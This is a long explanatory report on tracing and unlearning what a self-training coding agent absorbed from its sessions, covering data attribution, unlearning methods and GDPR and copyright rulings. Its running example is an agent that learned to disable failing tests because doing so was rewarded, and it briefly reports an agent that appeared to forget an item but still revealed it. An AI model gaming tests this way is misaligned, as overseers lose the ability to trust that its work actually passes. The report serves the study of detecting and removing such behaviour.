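
*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids *H* by working backwards through the training run. At each step, it calculates how a small change in the importance of each example would have affected the final model. In the one-weight model, this gives the correct 0.5.

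To test MAGIC, researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion weights, on many versions of its training data, each missing a random 1%. MAGIC's ranking of the resulting errors had a correlation of 0.97 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Two widely used approximations did no better than chance. MAGIC became less accurate as more data was removed. *GUILD* (2026) used the method to score whole trajectories in imitation learning, where a model learns by copying recorded behaviour.

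MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as the training run, and it has to repeat the calculation for every behaviour being traced. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the total compute by processing a weighted mix of several behaviours in each backward pass, then estimating the separate results from a few mixes.

Long training runs are a bigger obstacle. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch to do arithmetic. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of only 0.17 to 0.22 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.86 to 0.99 over stretches of 100 steps. The ranking of individual pieces of training data also changed almost entirely with another random seed. The company could therefore learn little about a rebuilt model from a score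 for Tuesday's episode, and attribution would probably not work across 144 updates.

An attribution method can also point to the wrong text. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models with and without the sentences that connected two things, such as Paris and France, and checked whether three approximate influence methods could find those sentences. Of the ten examples that a method ranked highest for a fact, at most 35% mentioned both things. For a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of one method's top examples mentioned only one. A company searching for the source of the address this way might get a list of other bug reports from the same customer.

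Nautiyal (2026) planted a habit with a known cause in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* and found that reinforcement learning adds further problems. A small model learned to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT" because some of its attempts earned a bonus reward. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the bonus attempts reduced how often the model gave that answer by 15 to 35 percentage points, while leaving out the same number of random attempts made no difference.

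The attribution methods identified the training steps in which the model had learned something, but they could not reliably pick out the attempts responsible. Ranking steps by the size of the weight change, without considering the habit, worked about as well. When Nautiyal scored each attempt separately, the results changed from one random seed to the next.

### Thousands of similar episodes

Suppose 5,000 sessions in a month contained a rewarded shortcut like Tuesday's, and a few hundred would have been enough to teach the habit. Leaving out all 5,000 would remove the habit, but leaving out any one would change almost nothing, so even a perfect attribution method would give each session a score near zero.

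The usual way to score a group of training examples is to add up their individual scores, which underestimates the effect of removing many similar examples. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for each pair of examples, which is large when both push the model's behaviour the same way. The corrected scores matched the results of retraining much better in six tests on small models, none of them language models.

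Repetition also makes the individual examples harder to find. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, each stated in between 1 and 50 documents, and measured what share of those documents attribution methods ranked at the top. As the number of documents per fact rose, the share fell from about 90% to below 10% for one widely used method and from 70% to 45% for another.

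This is partly because the slope for a word shrinks as the model learns to predict it. The slope contains the factor (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives the word. At *p* = 0.99, the slope is a hundredth of what it would be without the factor, so an episode that taught the model something it now does confidently can look irrelevant. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document, which raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

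An ordinary keyword search also did well in their tests, because each fact contained distinctive names. The company could likewise search its trajectories for "Mill Lane" if it still had them. A keyword search for the habit of disabling tests would be less reliable, because disabling a test can look different in every project.

The company has a better chance of tracing a behaviour to a whole category of episodes. When Lee and colleagues continued training a model without any worked examples, it solved none of 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 when they removed as much data at random. Patterns at the category level also held across random seeds. The company could retrain once without any episode in which the agent disabled a test and see whether the habit disappears. If it doesn't, the remaining episodes may still be the cause, since Dang and colleagues found that a deletion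 habit spread through trajectories that contained no deletions.

### A log of updates

Even if the company can't calculate causes, it can record what went into each update. The entry for Thursday's training might look like this:

| Update | Date | Trained from | Episodes | New checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 June | Base model, 9f3a… | Monday c41e…, Tuesday 07bd…, Wednesday e592… | 5d10… |

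The codes are hashes, which a program calculates from files. The same file always gives the same hash, and any change to the file gives a different one. The log should also include the training program's version and settings, the random seed and the order of the episodes. On 1 July, the company can look up Monday's episode, find update 1, and follow the "Trained from" column to every later checkpoint. For a shared model with a five-hour cycle, the log grows by 144 rows a month, each with a long list of episodes.

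The company can keep the log after it deletes the trajectories, because nobody can turn a hash back into the text. But someone who guesses the text can confirm the guess by calculating its hash. This is easy for a street address but practically impossible for a whole trajectory, so the company should hash only whole trajectories.

A hash cannot be used for attribution, however. Nautiyal's training logs held hashes instead of text, so the study could not score the original attempts one by one and had to generate new ones. MAGIC needs the text of every batch because it repeats parts of the training run. Under the 30-day rule, the company would have to calculate attribution scores before the trajectories expired, ideally right after each update, while the run to trace is still short.

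*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) already uses approximate attribution during training to filter a model's own attempts before the model learns from them. The company could save such scores in its log. But each score concerns one behaviour, so the log would help trace the disabled tests only if someone had computed scores for that behaviour in June.

### Declaring a change before training

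A company can also check where an update changed the model, without knowing which episode was responsible. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, a paper from November 2026, propose that a developer declare this in advance. Before training, the developer describes the kinds of input on which the model should change, such as medical questions, and publishes a hash of the description so that nobody can rewrite it later. This region is the declared change envelope. After training, the developer runs the old and new models on the same inputs and calculates

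leakage = share of inputs outside the envelope on which the two models decide differently

The inputs need no correct answers, because the test only compares the two models. If the true leakage were 2%, the chance of seeing no difference on 149 inputs would be 0.98¹⁴⁹, or about 5%. Certifying a 2% limit with 95% confidence therefore takes at least 149 inputs. Usama and Qadir's tests need 172 or 451 when nothing leaks, depending on whether the developer fixes the limit in advance. The extra inputs let an operator check results as they arrive and stop at any time without making the certificate unreliable.

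Ordinary updates failed the test. When Usama and Qadir fine-tuned a Qwen model on medical questions, the model changed 22.1% of its medical decisions and 9.9% of its other decisions. Its accuracy outside medicine moved by only 1.1 points, so a standard accuracy test would have missed the changes there. They then added a second training goal, to match the old model's decisions on a sample of ordinary inputs. With a strong version of this goal, leakage fell to 1.4%, and they certified a 5% limit after 650 inputs.

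The certificates add up over a series of updates, because total drift outside all the declared envelopes is at most the sum of the leakages. With a 5% limit per update, that sum reaches 100% after 20 updates and no longer limits the drift. A model updated every five hours would get there in just over four days, or in just under 21 days with a 1% limit. Much lower limits aren't achievable, because running the unchanged model on differently grouped inputs alters 0.4% to 1.2% of its decisions. Comparing the newest model directly with the oldest gives a tighter bound, but the company would have to keep the old checkpoint, which may contain expired episodes.

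Usama and Qadir's certificates cover short decisions, mostly multiple-choice answers. In open-ended chat, regrouping the inputs changed the substance of 11% to 21% of the unchanged model's responses, so no update could be certified. They did not test reinforcement learning on long user sessions, the method Cursor uses to train Composer. A low average can also hide a concentrated change. One of their updates had an average leakage of 5.3% but altered about 90% of the answers in one group of related questions.

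The company could apply the test to an agent's behaviour by reducing the behaviour to a yes-or-no decision, such as whether the agent disables a failing test. If the declared envelope covered only database builds, new cases of disabled tests in other projects would count as leakage. But a habit that appeared in 2% of those projects would pass under a 5% limit. The company's test could more easily miss the address, because a model can learn where a customer lives without changing any of the decisions the company compares.

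## Deleting one episode from a trained model

Sometimes the company knows exactly which episode it wants to delete, because the episode has reached its end date or a customer has asked for its deletion. Much of the research on unlearning, or removing the effect of particular data from a trained model, began with laws that give people a right to have their personal data deleted. It therefore mostly assumes that one person supplied each record and that nobody else's data depends on it, assumptions that don't hold for an agent's episodes.

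### The retraining standard

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, gave a definition that much later work follows. A developer can train a model on all the data and then unlearn a record *z*, or can leave *z* out from the start. Unlearning succeeds if

distribution of models after training with *z* and unlearning it = distribution of models after training without *z*

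The definition compares distributions because training is partly random. Two runs on the same data usually end with different weights, and runs on different data can end with the same ones. Nobody can therefore prove a deletion by inspecting the weights. The evidence has to come from the procedure that produced them. A training program that ignored its data would also satisfy the definition, so the definition is useful only if the model must also keep its other abilities.

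"Training without *z*" can mean several things. In the simplified calculation for Thursday 4 June, the program changed each weight by −*η* × (*a* + *b* + *c*) / 3. Without Monday's episode, it could still divide by three and change the weight by −*η* × (*b* + *c*) / 3. It could also divide by two and use −*η* × (*b* + *c*) / 2, which is a step 1.5 times as large. Both versions train only on Tuesday's and Wednesday's episodes.

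*Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes the same problem in a language model with 160 million weights. Repeating the training in three ways on the same remaining records gave different weights. Only the version that kept every remaining record in its original place reproduced the reference model the researchers had specified. The company would have to choose its version before the first deletion. Otherwise, it could later pick whichever comparison looked best.

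### An agent would have had a different history

The retraining standard holds the rest of the data fixed. This is reasonable for a shop's sales records, because one customer's purchases stay the same when another withdraws. But suppose the company trained its agent a second time on Thursday 11 June, using the episodes from 5 to 10 June. The agent that produced those episodes had already learned from Tuesday's disabled test. Without that lesson, it would have taken different actions and received different results, so the second training run would have used different data.

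Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, define forgetting for a running agent by comparing it with a twin that never saw the item. If the item arrives at step *τ* of a session with *T* steps, the two agents are identical up to step *τ* − 1. Every later step may depend on the item, so the program has to return to a checkpoint and repeat

*T* − *τ* + 1 steps.

If an address arrives at step 80 of 100, rerunning the session from that step takes 21 steps instead of 100. The result is exact only if the model always makes the same choice from the same input, the other inputs stay as recorded, and the program can undo everything the agent did outside the session.

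Those conditions are hard to meet for training. To rebuild the history without Tuesday, the company would have to run a clean agent through every task since 4 June. But the customers had replied to a different agent, and other people have since changed the code.

Retraining on the remaining episodes can even reveal the deleted one. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) shows this with a "model" that is only the sum of the numbers in a database. One database holds −2, −1 and 2, and another holds −2, 1 and 2. If the published sum is below zero, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion. Otherwise, everyone with a positive number does. The first database has a sum of −1, so the negative numbers are deleted and the new sum is 2. The second has a sum of 1, so the positive numbers are deleted and the new sum is −2. An outsider who knows this rule can tell from the final sum whether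 the database had held −1 or 1, even though the operator deleted that record and recalculated the sum correctly.

In this example, the deleted record affected which other records remained. An agent creates the same kind of dependence every time it trains on its own work, because its model helps generate the next round of training data.

For repeated deletions, *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) gives each request its own reference history, in which that group of data was never present but the earlier deletions still took place. The current model has one certificate for each deleted group. A company that deleted one day's episodes every night would have 30 certificates after 30 days, each with a different reference history.

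### Three meanings of deletion

"Delete Tuesday's episode" can mean removing one training example, removing the example and everything it influenced, or making the model match a reference on specified tests. Suppose the agent disabled another test in two of the episodes from 5 to 10 June.

To remove only the training example, the company would return to the checkpoint from before 4 June and retrain on all the other episodes. This satisfies the retraining standard as Bourtoule and colleagues wrote it. But the two later episodes still contain a disabled test and a reward, so the new model could learn the habit from them. Dropping those two might not be enough, since Dang and colleagues found that a deletion habit spread through trajectories with no deletions in them.

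Removing everything the episode influenced is much more drastic. Tuesday's episode influenced all the work the agent did after the first training, so only Monday's and Wednesday's episodes would remain. The model could keep the build order but would lose the habit, unless the base model already had it. If the company did this on 2 July, when Tuesday's episode expires, it would throw away four weeks of episodes to delete one. An episode can also influence later ones through the agent's surroundings. The payment test stayed off in the project's code, so if Wednesday's work was on the same project, that episode would have to be removed too, and the model would lose the build order.

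To match a reference, the company would choose a model, such as the checkpoint from before 4 June, and a set of tasks, such as 1,000 coding tasks that each include a failing test. Suppose the old checkpoint disables the test in 30 tasks and the current agent does so in 120. The company could train the agent until the count fell to about 30. A result of 34 would be fine, because chance often produces a gap of that size. A result of zero would be suspicious, because disabling a test is sometimes right, for example when it checks a feature that no longer exists, and an agent that had never learned the shortcut would still do it in some tasks.

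For a habit, matching a reference is the most useful of these meanings. The company cares about what the agent does, and it can run the test in August, after the trajectories have expired, if it still has a suitable reference. But passing supports a claim of removal only for the conditions and times tested. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) stresses that exact unlearning requires equal distributions, and that agreement on a finite set of prompts is not enough.

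A model can fail every question about the address and still hold a trace of it, so a good test score is a poor substitute for removal. Removing the training example and any later episode that repeats the address works better here. A keyword search can find those later episodes until the trajectories expire.

### Retraining one shard at a time

Retraining from scratch without the deleted data meets the standard by definition, but it is slow for a large model. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the work by dividing the data into shards and training a separate model on each, with no updates exchanged between models. The system answers a question by taking a majority vote of the models' predictions. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held it.

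With ten shards, one deletion means redoing a tenth of the data. Several deletions at once often land in different shards. If the system has *S* shards and *K* randomly placed records to delete, the expected number of shards to retrain is

*S* × (1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*)

| Records to delete | Shards to retrain, out of ten |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 6.5 |
| 30 | 9.6 |

Ten deletions therefore require about 65% of the computation of a full retraining, and 30 require nearly all of it. More shards would reduce this computation, but each model would then learn from less data.

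Slicing reduces retraining further by adding a shard's data in stages and saving a checkpoint before each one, so that training can restart from the last checkpoint that lacks the deleted record. On average, this makes retraining for a single deletion at most 1.5 times as fast, though the gain is much larger when the record falls in one of the last stages. Any checkpoint saved after the record was added must also be deleted. Chourasia and Shah warn that a method can meet the retraining standard at each release and still reveal deleted data over several releases if it keeps computations that depended on that data.

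On a set of shopping records, 20 shards with 50 slices each made unlearning 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 categories, unlearning was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy, counting a correct answer anywhere in the model's top five guesses, fell by 19.45 points. The loss was much smaller when all the models started from one already trained on ImageNet and learned a new set of images. With ten shards, they came within about four points of a single model. Fine-tuning an agent resembles this last test, because the base model can already write and code before it trains on any episodes.

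Bourtoule and colleagues also suggest grouping the records that people are most likely to delete. A retention rule makes this easy, because the company knows every end date in advance. With one shard per day, the nightly job could drop the oldest shard and retrain nothing, much as it would delete a dated adapter. But if a customer asked to erase ten episodes scattered at random over 30 daily shards, the company would have to retrain about 8.6 shards on average. If episodes were sorted by customer instead, a customer's request would affect one shard, but each night's expiry would affect many.

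An agent also breaks the isolation between shards. If ten models vote on every action, each new episode reflects all ten, including the one trained on Tuesday's episode. When the company trains on the new episodes, Tuesday's influence spreads to other shards. A related weakness is that the ordinary guarantee for shards assumes that deletion requests do not depend on what the model has revealed. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) extends the guarantee to requests that do, by choosing each shard independently of the others. But the guarantee is still only that the result matches retraining on the remaining data, so the deleted episode's influence on the remaining episodes survives.

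*Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and Stone, 2022) is an early proposal for long-lived agents in which the system prepares for deletion as it learns. Its example is a household robot that helps someone through a medical treatment and has to forget it before a friend visits. The user labels each task "remember", "learn temporarily" or "forget". For a temporary task, the system copies its main network and trains only the copy. If the user later chooses "forget", the system deletes the copy and the stored examples. If the user chooses "remember", it trains the main network to imitate the copy on those examples.

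Deletion in this design is exact. In tests on small image datasets, the outputs after forgetting differed from those of networks that had never learned the task about as much as those networks' outputs differed from one another. The design needs a full extra network for every temporary task, though adapters would now reduce this overhead. The label suits a retention rule well. The company could have the agent learn everything temporarily and promote the build order once it had proved useful. After promotion, however, the build order would be in the main network and no longer easy to remove.

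### Pushing a model away from an episode

Approximate methods change the existing weights instead of repeating the training. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to raise the model's error on the text to be forgotten. Used alone, it tends to damage the model's other abilities. Three common methods are meant to prevent this.

Gradient difference combines two goals in one calculation:

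loss = − error on the forgotten examples + error on the retained examples

Each step makes the forgotten answers less likely and trains on other examples to protect the rest.

KL minimisation also raises the error on the examples to be forgotten. On the retained examples, it penalises any change in the probabilities that the original model gave to each possible next word, even where that model's answers were wrong. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ.

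Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, makes the push weaker as it succeeds. In its simplest form it multiplies each forgotten example's gradient by

2*p* / (*p* + *p*₀)

where *p*₀ is the probability that the original model gave the recorded answer and *p* is the current one. The factor starts at 1. When the answer has become a hundred times less likely, the factor is about 0.02, so the program almost stops pushing. Plain gradient ascent has no such brake.

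These methods were mostly built for facts, but an agent can repeat an action without stating any fact about it. *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (Shi and Wang, 2026) gives an example close to the disabled test. An agent learns to put an alarm clock on a desk from a trajectory that also includes a hidden extra step, running a microwave. The task succeeds, so the whole trajectory earns a reward, and the agent may later run the microwave during other tasks. Making the agent forget how to run a microwave would be wrong, because some tasks require it.

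Shi and Wang's method uses reinforcement learning. The agent attempts the task several times, and the program adds the unwanted trajectory to the group as if the agent had just produced it, with a lower reward than any real attempt. Suppose four real attempts each earn 10 and the unwanted one gets 9.9. The usual method compares every attempt with the group average and scores the real attempts +0.5 each and the unwanted one −2. All four real attempts would then become more likely, though none was better than the others. Their method calculates the average from the real attempts only and caps the penalty, so the scores are 0 and −0.1.

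In experiments on simulated household tasks and online shopping, the agents stopped reproducing the unwanted trajectories and still completed their tasks. The experiments measured similarity only on the tasks that the unwanted trajectories came from, so they would not show whether an agent still ran the microwave in other tasks. The company would have to add a check for whether its agent still disabled tests in other tasks.

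All these methods need the text of the episode. If the nightly job deletes Tuesday's trajectory on 2 July and someone starts unlearning on 3 July, the program has no text to work from. The company would have to unlearn first and delete the record afterwards.

### Forgotten content that returns

An approximate method may make an answer hard to reach without removing it. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They took models that had supposedly forgotten a set of facts, fine-tuned them on some of those facts, and asked about others that nobody could have guessed from the ones in the fine-tuning. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning, so most of the information had still been in the weights. The results also suggest that facts learned in a separate fine-tuning stage, like the company's address,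 are easier to remove than facts from the original training.

Compression can have a similar effect without any training. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, studied unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before their weights were rounded to 4-bit codes, and 83% afterward. These methods move the weights so little that rounding often returns a weight to the code it had before unlearning. In-Cell Learning uses the same gap between codes to make an update removable, but here the gap lets rounding undo a deletion.

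An agent that learns from its own work retrains itself routinely, so unlearned data could return without an attacker deliberately retraining the model. Even unrelated training can bring private data back, as it did with the Enron addresses. A company that unlearned the address on 1 July would therefore need to test again after every update.

Those tests need a control. If the model relearns the address after ten training steps, that is weak evidence that it had retained the address unless a model that never saw it needs many more. Xu and colleagues recommend retraining or compressing a reference model in the same way and comparing the two. They also describe methods that search for the internal changes most likely to bring back a deleted answer and train the model to resist them. This training takes more computation, and resistance to one kind of recovery may not carry over to others.

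Unlearning more aggressively can also compromise privacy. In one comparison that the survey covers, gradient difference scored higher overall than a relative of NPO when the score left out privacy, but lower when it included privacy. Gradient difference had moved its model too far from one that had never seen the data, which an outsider can notice.

### Removing an item from the whole agent

An agent can also get a forgotten fact from its notes or its tools. Lin, Xu and colleagues (October 2026) tested all these routes together in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*. They trained two models, each with about eight billion weights, on facts about 200 invented authors. They then applied gradient difference, KL minimisation and NPO separately to each model to make it forget 5% of the authors, and connected the six resulting models to an external memory store. They scored answers by how many words they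 shared with the correct answer, on a scale up to 100.

| Model and method | Forgotten authors, model alone | Forgotten authors, with store | Other authors, model alone | Other authors, with store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient difference | 43.5 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 69.7 |
| Llama, KL | 47.9 | 45.9 | 50.4 | 71.2 |
| Llama, NPO | 27.0 | 32.1 | 34.4 | 46.9 |
| Qwen, gradient difference | 20.9 | 22.0 | 32.0 | 52.6 |
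| Qwen, KL | 16.8 | 30.1 | 19.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen, NPO | 21.9 | 27.5 | 24.7 | 51.6 |

Before unlearning, Llama scored about 50 on both the authors to be forgotten and the other authors, and Qwen scored about 43 on both. The methods that lowered scores most for the forgotten authors also lowered them most for the others. KL minimisation on Qwen cut the score for forgotten authors to 16.8 and the score for the others to 19.1.

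With the store attached, scores for the forgotten authors rose in five of the six models, though four of the increases were modest. Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore answers that unlearning removed from the weights. However, if the store held no record of the forgotten authors, as they describe, the agents cannot simply have looked the answers up. The notes on other authors may have shown the models what kind of wording to use, which would raise a score based on shared words. They may also have helped the models recall facts that unlearning had only suppressed. Both explanations are consistent with the scores.

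Giving the models a search tool lowered the scores for both groups. One Qwen model returned empty answers to 58% of the questions about forgotten authors, which is not evidence of forgetting. With both the store and the tool, the Qwen model treated with KL minimisation scored 36.9 on the forgotten authors, the highest of the three Qwen agents, although it had scored lowest without them. A company that compared unlearning methods on the bare model could choose the wrong one for its agent.

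*Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) describes a single procedure for removing data from both an agent's weights and its memory stores. It aims to prevent what the paper calls backflow. An agent that has forgotten a fact in its weights may read it in an old note and learn it again in the next round of training, and an agent with clean notes may write the fact back into them from its weights. The system first blocks the item from retrieval, then follows links from the original record to summaries and other items made from it, and removes those that rest only on the deleted record. It then trains the model to respond to questions about the forgotten data like a network with random weights, which has no information about them, and trains on retained examples to preserve the rest of the model's knowledge.

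The test used medical exam questions, 100 of which the system had to forget. Its accuracy on those 100 when answering from the memory store fell from 78% to 14%. An attacker who tried to tell which questions had been in the training data scored 0.637 before the deletion and 0.552 after, where 0.5 is guessing. Cleaning only the weights gave 0.583 and cleaning only the store gave 0.621, so cleaning both worked best.

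By the retraining standard, though, the agent forgot too much. It answered 73% of the forgotten questions correctly, compared with 92.5% of new questions of the same kind. A model that had never seen the forgotten questions should do about as well on them as on the new ones, so the gap reveals what was deleted.

An open session holds another copy. When Yao and colleagues deleted a memory record during a session, the agent revealed the item as often as if they had done nothing, because the item was already in its summaries and plans. When they told the agent to forget the item, it seemed to comply, but it revealed the item in every case once they asked in six different ways. After they removed the item from the source text, the agent never repeated a withdrawn preference but still acted on it in 80% of episodes. Replaying the session from the point where the item entered worked as well as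 starting over. A company that trains on trajectories should therefore repair or discard any open session before training on it.

### Training knowledge into a removable part

Gradient routing decides in advance where a model will store certain knowledge. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced it in 2024. The developer labels some of the training examples and reserves some of the weights for them. During training, the program calculates the slope for each weight as usual and then multiplies it by a mask *m*:

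new weight = old weight − *η* × *m* × slope

For a labelled example, *m* is 1 for the reserved weights and 0 for the others, so only the reserved weights learn from it. The developer can then remove the knowledge by setting the reserved weights to zero. The separation also worked when only some of the relevant examples were labelled, because unlabelled examples on the same subject tended to change the reserved weights too.

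Shilov and colleagues (2025) improved the method in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a model on English Wikipedia, routed biology knowledge into reserved weights and then removed those weights. When some labels were wrong, this gave a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than leaving the labelled text out of training. Restoring the biology knowledge by fine-tuning took seven times as many steps as after RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal signals on the unwanted text.

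The company could use routing for customer details, because a program can spot most addresses before training. Clearing the reserved weights would delete all the details at once, so the company would need a separate set of weights for each month or week for details to expire on time. The disabled test is harder to route, because nobody had recognised it as a fault when the agent trained on it. The company could label every episode in which the agent edits a test, but that would also route legitimate repairs into the reserved weights.

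Later episodes are again a problem. The reserved weights affect everything the agent does while they are in use, and some of its later trajectories will carry no label. Training on those could move the habit into the ordinary weights. The company could avoid this by collecting training data only with the reserved weights switched off, but the agent would perform worse during collection.

### Limiting each record's influence beforehand

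Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a model in the first place. A training method has this property if, for every possible outcome and every record *z*,

probability of the outcome with *z* ≤ e^*ε* × probability of the outcome without *z*

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. Practical versions add a small allowance to the right-hand side. With *ε* = 0.1, including Monday's episode could make any outcome at most 1.11 times as likely. With *ε* = 1, the factor is 2.7. Developers usually achieve this by capping the size of each record's contribution to an update and adding random noise.

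Differential privacy does not delete a record. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that it allows each record a small influence, whereas a deleted record should have none. Setting *ε* to 0 would remove that influence, but the model could then learn nothing from any record. The protection also weakens when the same information appears in several episodes. If the address appears in four episodes and *ε* is 1 for each, the limit on their combined influence is e⁴, or a factor of about 55.

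For agents, the advantage of this limit is that it also applies to anything computed from the trained model alone, including the agent's actions in later episodes and any model trained on them, as long as nobody uses the original record again. The retraining standard doesn't have this property, which is why Chourasia and Shah's database could leak a record even after a perfect recalculation. They prove that when later requests depend on published models, deleted records are private only if the remaining records are private too. Their proposed method adds noise throughout training, which protects the current records and gradually erases traces of deleted ones as training continues on the rest.

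The noise reduces accuracy. For simple models whose error has a single lowest point, Chourasia and Shah's bound on the extra error is proportional to the number of weights and inversely proportional to the square of the number of records, so doubling the records cuts the bound to a quarter. The company has only three episodes, and noise that hid Monday's would probably hide Wednesday's build order too. A shared model with thousands of sessions in each update is in a much better position, although it also has far more weights.

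Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one session. It would therefore protect an address that appeared in a single session, but it wouldn't stop the model from learning a shortcut that was rewarded in thousands of sessions.

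## How existing law treats a model trained on a record

If the customer from Monday's bug report asks the company on 10 June to erase their address, the company can delete the trajectory that afternoon. Any duty to act on the model as well depends on whether the law treats the weights as storing the address, and regulators and courts disagree about that.

### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people demand that a company erase their personal data in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs the data for its original purpose or processed it unlawfully. Exceptions include data needed for a legal claim. The company normally has one month to respond. Article 5 also forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, even if nobody asks for deletion, and a 30-day rule is one way to comply.

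Personal data means information about an identifiable person, and only Monday's episode clearly contains any. The disabled test and the build order in the other two episodes are facts about software, so nobody has a right under Article 17 to have them removed.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, issued its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority. The opinion concludes that a trained model is not always anonymous. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and it still counts as personal data if someone can get it out. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely, for every person in the training data, that someone could extract their data from the parameters or that a query could produce it, even by accident. The authorities must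 consider every method that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

Whether the maintenance company's model is personal data could depend on how the company trained it. An address that appeared once in a long trajectory is hard to extract from an adapter, so the company might be able to show that its model is anonymous. But the EDPB treats a model as personal data if it was designed to answer questions about people in its training data. TMEM's adapter seems to fit that description, because TMEM trains it on questions and answers that can include the customer's address. So do the adapters that CLAM and RPMem build for each user, which are also the easiest memories to erase.

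The company would have to prove its claim. The EDPB expects records of who tested the model, when, how and with what result, and it warns that passing a test against known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. An authority that cannot confirm the claim from the documents may find that the company broke its duty to demonstrate compliance. The company should therefore test for the address before deleting Monday's trajectory and keep the results afterwards. It would also have to repeat the test after each update.

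The opinion divides a model's life into development and deployment, with development ending when the model goes into use. An agent that trains on its own work does both at once, because the data it collects from customers in deployment becomes the training data for its next version. The company could follow one of the EDPB's suggestions and leave a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it, so that people can object first. The three days from Monday to Thursday are probably too short for a customer who doesn't know that the agent read the bug report.

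### The view from Hamburg

The Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), published five months before the EDPB's opinion, takes the opposite position, arguing that a language model stores no personal data, so nobody can demand erasure from the model itself. People can still make demands about a system's inputs and outputs.

The commissioner argues that a model splits the name "Mia Müller" into fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and that its weights hold only the relationships between them. The weights might make "ller" likely to follow "Mü", but this reflects a pattern in German, and none of the fragments refers to a particular woman. The commissioner contrasts these fragments with a vehicle identification number, which looks meaningless but exists to identify one car and, through it, the owner. The Danish data protection authority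 reached a similar conclusion by comparing a model to a statistical report.

This argument seems to apply equally to a text file, where no single letter refers to anyone but the file can still hold a name and address. What matters is whether the parts together produce the information. The EDPB makes a similar point when it counts information as personal data even if someone has encoded it so that its link to a person is not obvious.

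The commissioner has a stronger argument about effort. Under the case law of the EU's top court, information counts as personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. The commissioner argues that extracting training data takes expertise and money, may be illegal, and can be confirmed only by someone who has the original text. That is reasonable for an outsider attacking a huge public model, but weaker for the maintenance company, which has the weights and knows what to ask. Under the 30-day rule, the company also loses the ability to check the model's answer once it deletes Monday's trajectory. By the commissioner's argument, that deletion would strengthen the company's claim that the model holds no personal data, even though the customer could still recognise the address.

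*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues, contrary to Hamburg's position, that memorised personal data can make the model itself personal data. California settled the question with an amendment to its privacy law, effective January 2025, which provides that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it.

If the Hamburg view prevailed, the company could meet the customer's request by deleting the trajectory and blocking the address in the agent's replies. But training would still need a legal basis. The commissioner advises companies to fine-tune with as little personal data as possible and to prefer synthetic data, and requires them to respect people's rights during training. On 4 June, the company would have had to justify including the address in the training data.

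### Song lyrics in Munich

Copyright law raises the similar question of whether a model trained on a work contains a copy of it. Two courts ruled on this a week apart in November 2025.

GEMA, which manages music rights for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine songs. Simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos", led ChatGPT to produce the lyrics, sometimes exactly and sometimes slightly altered. The Munich Regional Court ruled on 11 November that the lyrics were physically fixed in the models (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). The judges could establish this by comparing the original lyrics with the output, so they did not need to see the training data. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*, it did not matter that the model stored the lyrics as probability values instead of a plain copy.

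EU law allows some copying for text and data mining (analysing large amounts of data by computer). The court ruled that this covers assembling the training data but not the copies that training leaves in the model. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in the model and its outputs, and to pay damages. Conventus Law's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court* reports that the judges acknowledged that training data is hard to remove from a model but still held the provider responsible. Filtering the outputs would be the easiest response, but it would leave the copies in the model.

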